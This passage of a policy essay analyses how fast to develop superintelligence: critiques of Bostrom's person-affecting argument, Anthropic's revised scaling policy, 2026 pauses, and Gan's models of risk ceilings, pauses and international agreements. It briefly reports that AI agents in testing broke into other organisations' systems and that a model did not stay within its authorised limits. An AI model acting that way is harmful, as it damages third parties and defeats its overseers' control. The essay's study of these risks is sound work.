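Häggström, who has long counted Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, was shocked by the paper. He finds the case for hurrying abhorrent in present circumstances. He complains that the paper's focus on existing people lets Bostrom deny responsibility, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations, which Bostrom has said "might never get done".

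Another critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who will kill anyone to stay alive. If earlier generations had followed it, the critic argued, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom had already told another reader that the view could be one part of a more plausible morality, like a party in a "moral parliament", and that the parts are worth studying separately. He replied to this critic that three of his earlier papers focus mostly on the impersonal view, which he thinks is further than the person-affecting view from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people in future millennia, and often leave later generations with debts. The critic answered that governments do plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from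 being indifferent to extinction.

Both sides are partly right about governments, but even modest concern for the future changes the answer a great deal. One reader suggested asking what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example where the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching on the best date for existing people gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they accepted about 820, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would cut the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so existing people could make humanity much safer while giving up relatively little of it.

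Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model leaves out much of what living people care about, which may include their children's happiness, the survival of the world, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He had already argued in the paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents. He said the wish for the world to survive belongs in the analysis he had postponed. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and noted that most people already use devices they don't understand.

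The argument about relatives is reasonable when everyone concerned is alive, but it does not cover people who hope for grandchildren who have not been born. The wish for humanity to survive cannot be left to a separate analysis either, because existing people have that wish, and a catastrophe would frustrate it along with their wish to live. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. That is a guess, and people might answer differently after thinking about it, but Bostrom's paper has no evidence that they would accept the risks it calculates.

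### The patient's consent

Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population, though not necessarily everyone, should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Kulveit made a related point about the comparison with surgery. He thought it left the decision to a planner and gave the patient's own preferences no role.

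Bostrom answered Kulveit that the patient in the surgery example presumably does make the final decision, and an analysis of the odds can help the patient make it. Similarly, he said, one can study how a launch would affect different people without first settling who should decide. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

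This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on it without asking the people affected. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds are excellent. Launching the AI would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy young people who could safely wait for a better surgeon. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30. A 30-year-old who cared only about living longer would want to wait until the risk was about 5%, on the assumptions that led Bostrom to 19% but with a realistic death rate. So even if everyone voted only to extend their own life, a majority might well reject a launch at 19%.

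## Companies and governments weigh speed against risk in 2026

In 2026, without any vote on how much risk to accept, the heads of a few AI companies decided how fast to go, mostly under rules they had written themselves. Anthropic rewrote its rules in February. It had originally promised to pause whenever its protections fell behind its models, whatever its rivals were doing. Its firmest promises now depend on how close and how careful those rivals are.

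### From the old pledge to the new one

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not accept other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, except in an extreme emergency. By May 2025, Anthropic had specified what a pause would involve. If Anthropic could not immediately provide the stronger protections a model needed, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete it if the problem was the risk of theft. It would also stop training equally capable models until its security was adequate.

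Under a footnote in the same version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the size of the overall risk and press the American government to act. So even before the February 2026 rewrite moved this argument to the introduction, Anthropic had accepted that other developers' recklessness might justify lowering its requirements.

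Version 3 lists the precautions that Anthropic plans to take whatever anyone else does, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic recommends the second list but "cannot commit to following" it alone. The lists differ most for a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under the industry recommendations, a developer with such a model should be able to argue strongly that the model won't cause a catastrophe by itself and that nobody could use it to cause one, including the company's own chief executive or a powerful state that stole it. Anthropic's own plans for that stage are ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside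 expert. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that these measures will make the model safe enough.

The promise to delay is now in an appendix, and it applies only in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
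| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the first two. Since July, Anthropic has added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

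These rules roughly follow the break-even calculation, which allows a project much less risk when its rival is slow. Anthropic gives no figures but is strict when it has a clear lead and makes no firm promise when a careless rival is close. Bostrom also prefers a pause that lasts only as long as the leading project's head start.

The first row may never apply. Several companies are within months of each other, so none has clear evidence that it is alone in front. If all of them adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to delay. The second row is also hard to meet, because a single secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four relevant competitors each had an independent 80% chance of showing that they are careful, the condition would be met only 41% of the time.

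Anthropic may also use a "marginal risk analysis" to defend going ahead, arguing that its own systems add little to a danger that others would create anyway. If it relies heavily on this argument, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what good it would do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with some oversight of the company, must both approve.

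Those are useful checks, but they don't remove a flaw in the argument. Suppose four companies each plan to launch an AI with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 59%. If one company stopped, it would still be 49%, so each company can truthfully say it adds only about ten percentage points. If all four launch for that reason, the risk remains 59%. An authority that could bind all of them would compare 59% with zero. Anthropic recognises this and says that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

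### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds in the old policy. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

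Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but an ambiguous result was unlikely to do that in a hostile political climate. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections. RAND, a research organisation, reported that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

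The third reason explains why a company shouldn't promise to meet the standard, but not why it shouldn't promise, as Anthropic did in 2023, to stop until it can. For that, Anthropic relies on its claim that if it paused while its competitors went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true.

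But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". A promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to pause. That is more honest than breaking the promise later, but it gives competitors and governments less reason to rely on the next one. This matters because, in race models, a convincing commitment to slow down is one of the few things that lets everybody slow down.

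One critic objected that if the pledge had always depended on other companies making similar ones, Anthropic could have written that down. I think this is right about the 2023 text, which explicitly ruled out that excuse. In April, after readers asked about the new version, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. No one had doubted this, but the old policy mattered because it specified when Anthropic would have to pause.

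### The pauses of the summer

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August.

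OpenAI first responded by stopping part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). After another incident in September, it paused most work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

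OpenAI paused in August over a bad test result while its rivals were close behind, so a company can stop even in a race. This is limited evidence, because the pause was short and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Stopping is also easier when a system has plainly misbehaved than when it passes every test but may still be dangerous.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei argued that slower gains in capability could give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment, study models' internals and test them. The benefit depends on how fast research reduces the risk. Two more years would reduce a launch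 risk of 25% to about 20% if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and to about 6% if it removes half.

President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, which has no legal force (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Neither agreement limited how fast a company could develop AI or how much risk it could take.

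### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project, a group that makes forecasts about AI, published its proposals before Amodei's essay. By "pacing" it means controlling when companies in a given place develop AI above a chosen level of capability. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could require this already, with little preparation. It offers four options:

- A temporary pause in improving the most advanced models, with all computing power going to customers.
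- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.
- A lag on the models that companies use for their own AI research, for example nine months.
- A risk ceiling, under which outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates and the government caps it, for example at a 1% existential risk per month.

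Only the ceiling directly specifies how much risk a company may take, and 1% a month is a lot. If three leading companies were all at the limit, the world would face a risk of about 3% a month, which adds up to 31% over a year and passes 50% in just under two years. Stuart Russell's looser limit, one in 100 million a year, is about 30 million times lower than that yearly risk. The ceiling makes sense only as an emergency measure for people who think the alternative is much worse.

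The AI Futures Project expects a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to do all of software engineering and ends with one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. It estimates that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. It also estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A government might therefore want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late.

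### Can a government promise both?

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out when the two promises are compatible. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes catastrophe to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and writes the danger at any moment as

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × exp(−S).

State hazard comes from using a model of a given capability, and step hazard comes from moving to a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from the current model and every later one. The government doesn't know how fast research increases S, so a promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at the slowest rate the government can't rule out.

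The ceiling in Gan's main scenario is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. At full speed, developers would exceed it after about 13 months. By the end, the hazard rate would be 1.2 a month. If it stayed there, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 70%. (A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model alone would be 2.82 a month.

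That is 57 times the ceiling. Halving it five times would reduce it 32-fold and halving it six times would reduce it 64-fold, so safety research has to achieve about 5.8 halvings. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level, 5% of a company's computing power, removes 8.3% of all later danger. Using all the computing power makes the research only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with its square root. A halving then takes 2.9 months, and

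5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

No schedule can avoid this minimum, because the knowledge has to exist before the final model does. The government has 30 months to work with, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. That looks comfortable, but the 17 months assume that nobody does anything except safety research, and they grow if the research is less productive than expected:

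| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's main estimate | Least time needed | Can both promises hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, just |
| 60% | 29 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 months | No |

If productivity is below about 57%, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no policy can satisfy both promises. A stricter ceiling raises both the minimum and this threshold. With a ceiling of 1% per company, the AI Futures Project's own example, the final model's risk would be 94 times the ceiling, the minimum would rise to about 19 months, and the promises would conflict at any productivity below 64%.

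### Learn first, then replay

At productivities of 69% and above, both promises can hold because of a policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The second stage takes a smaller share of the company's computing power because that power keeps growing during the first. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Research that would have taken half of its computing power at the start now takes an eighth, leaving seven-eighths for safety. At 69% productivity, the danger reaches the ceiling only with the final model, and the total chance of catastrophe is 8%.

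Gan compares this 8% with the 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% figure is for safety research at normal productivity. If safety research were only 69% as productive, the risk at full speed would be about 88%, with the other assumptions unchanged. At normal productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2%.

Customers pay for this. They get nothing for two and a half years, because safety and capability research use all the computing power. Over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. Gan also considers two cheaper versions:

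| Version | Months of learning first | Lowest productivity at which it works | Risk at normal productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare computing power goes to safety | 12 | 69% | 2% | 13% |
| Safety returns to its usual 5% after the first year | 12 | 108% | 9% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest version that works at normal productivity | 7.5 | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

Better evidence about safety research would therefore save money as well as lives. A government could choose the cheapest version if it could rule out below-normal productivity, but would have to pay for the most expensive if it could rule out only productivity below 69%.

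The low risks come more from the learning than from the ceiling. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. A monthly limit controls the total risk only if the monthly risk is well below the limit most of the time, as in Gan's plan. Gan notes that a limit on the total risk over the whole period would control the probability of catastrophe directly. Such a limit is closer to the launch risk in the break-even calculation, and I think it would be the better promise to ask for.

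### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the year of lead all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan presents the results as what those judgements imply. Gan chose the ceiling so that meeting it would take exactly the permitted year of delay, not because anyone had decided that this much danger was acceptable.

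The most important input is the estimate that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later danger, which nobody has measured. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that outside assessment combined with a cap on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and treated that reduction as the effect of a year's pause. A fairly small change in that judgement would reverse the result. If the AI Futures Project had expected a reduction only to 60%, the same method and ceiling would give a minimum of over 31 months instead of 17, and the two promises would be incompatible.

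Gan repeats the exercise with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, and the productivity needed stays the same because the ceiling shrinks in proportion. A fixed ceiling would be easier for a government to meet if AI were less dangerous.

If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling also works differently from the other three options. It lengthens the delay to keep the risk down, whereas a pause, a minimum share or a lag keeps the dates fixed and lets the risk rise. In Gan's scenario, the delay under a ceiling grows from 12 months to 25 if research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. With a rival a year behind, a government would be under great pressure to abandon the ceiling long before such a delay ended.

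Gan tested the rules in ten versions of the model that made different assumptions about safety research:

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | Falls by 15 to 71 percentage points |
| Year-long pause that moves research effort into safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Risk ceiling | Anything from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |
| Lag on models used for research | Anything from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |

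A rule meant to reduce risk can raise it if the world spends longer with each dangerous model and safety research makes no progress in that extra time. The ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay near the end of the takeoff period, when the models are most dangerous. The minimum shares and the early pause are more reliable because they move effort into safety sooner.

### Should a pause come early or late?

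Bostrom recommends pausing late, once developers have built the system they might launch. In Gan's benchmark, an early month is worth more. Here danger is easiest to count as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% risk is an H of 1.386. A month's pause saves about

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come and w is the monthly danger from the model already in use. At the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later on, A is smaller because some of the danger has passed, and w is larger because the current model is more dangerous. After about 16 months the saving becomes negative, and pausing makes things worse.

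This benchmark assumes that safety research is as productive on weak models as on strong ones, and that everything researchers learn from the weak ones still works later. Bostrom's case for a late pause assumes neither. Gan changes both assumptions for a 12-month pause that moves all capability research into safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
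|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

The best time to pause depends mainly on how much of what people learn from weaker models carries over to stronger ones. If all of it does, pausing at once is best even when research later becomes three times as productive. A year's pause at the start already removes 89% of the later danger in this scenario, so more productive research has little left to remove. If half the knowledge is lost and later research is also much more productive, it is better to wait about nine months before pausing.

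Even then, the two dates differ by only about three percentage points. In this model, starting the pause too late could be disastrous, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, while starting too early does fairly little harm. Bostrom's argument would be stronger if early knowledge were nearly useless, but no one has good evidence on whether it is. Gan's early pause is also later than it sounds, since the model begins with an AI that can already do all of software engineering. It doesn't estimate what an earlier pause would achieve.

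A ceiling on monthly danger can also change the best date to start a pause. Under the assumptions in the last row, with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause leaves the final models too poorly protected, and a later one begins after the danger has passed the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, even though month 9.2 would leave less total risk.

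If computing power builds up while a company pauses, it can develop its next models faster when it resumes. In Gan's scenario this is a small advantage, because the company spends less time at each dangerous level. An early year-long pause cuts the risk by nearly five points even if researchers learn nothing from it. But if hurried advances are riskier than slow ones, the rush after a pause could undo the benefit.

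### Why an agreement may not last

All these plans assume the rival is a fixed 12 months away. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models the rival as a second country six months behind the leader. At first, the rival gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the rival therefore slows down and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

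Pacing rules in one country can make the world less safe. If the other country keeps racing, a risk ceiling or a lag reduces the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up using highly capable models of its own.

If both countries pause and continue only their safety research, neither falls behind the other and both face less danger. Either could still cheat by developing better models in secret, and the other would then have to discover this and restart its own programme before falling too far behind. An agreement can hold as long as each country gains at least as much from the pause as it gives up for the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

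Growing computing power makes that harder every month. If it doubles every six months, each country has 16 times as much after two years. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so a country that starts cheating at that point can do its own research four times as fast. The follower could reach the frozen frontier in 5.7 months instead of 12. That leaves much less time to respond, even if nobody has broken the agreement before then and the gap between the two countries' models is unchanged.

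In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile when that time falls below about 6.9 months:

| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, but none of the terms in the table would last five years. These estimates depend on assumed values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact months.

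The trend depends on computing power growing throughout the pause. An agreement that also froze computing power, similar to the chip limits MIRI's researchers have proposed, would keep the time to respond from shrinking in Gan's model. But it would also remove the extra computing power that lets learn-then-replay use a smaller share of the total. If computing power stood still during the year of learning and then grew as usual, the replay would again need half of it, and the policy would work only if safety research were at least 78% as productive as Gan's main estimate, instead of 69%.
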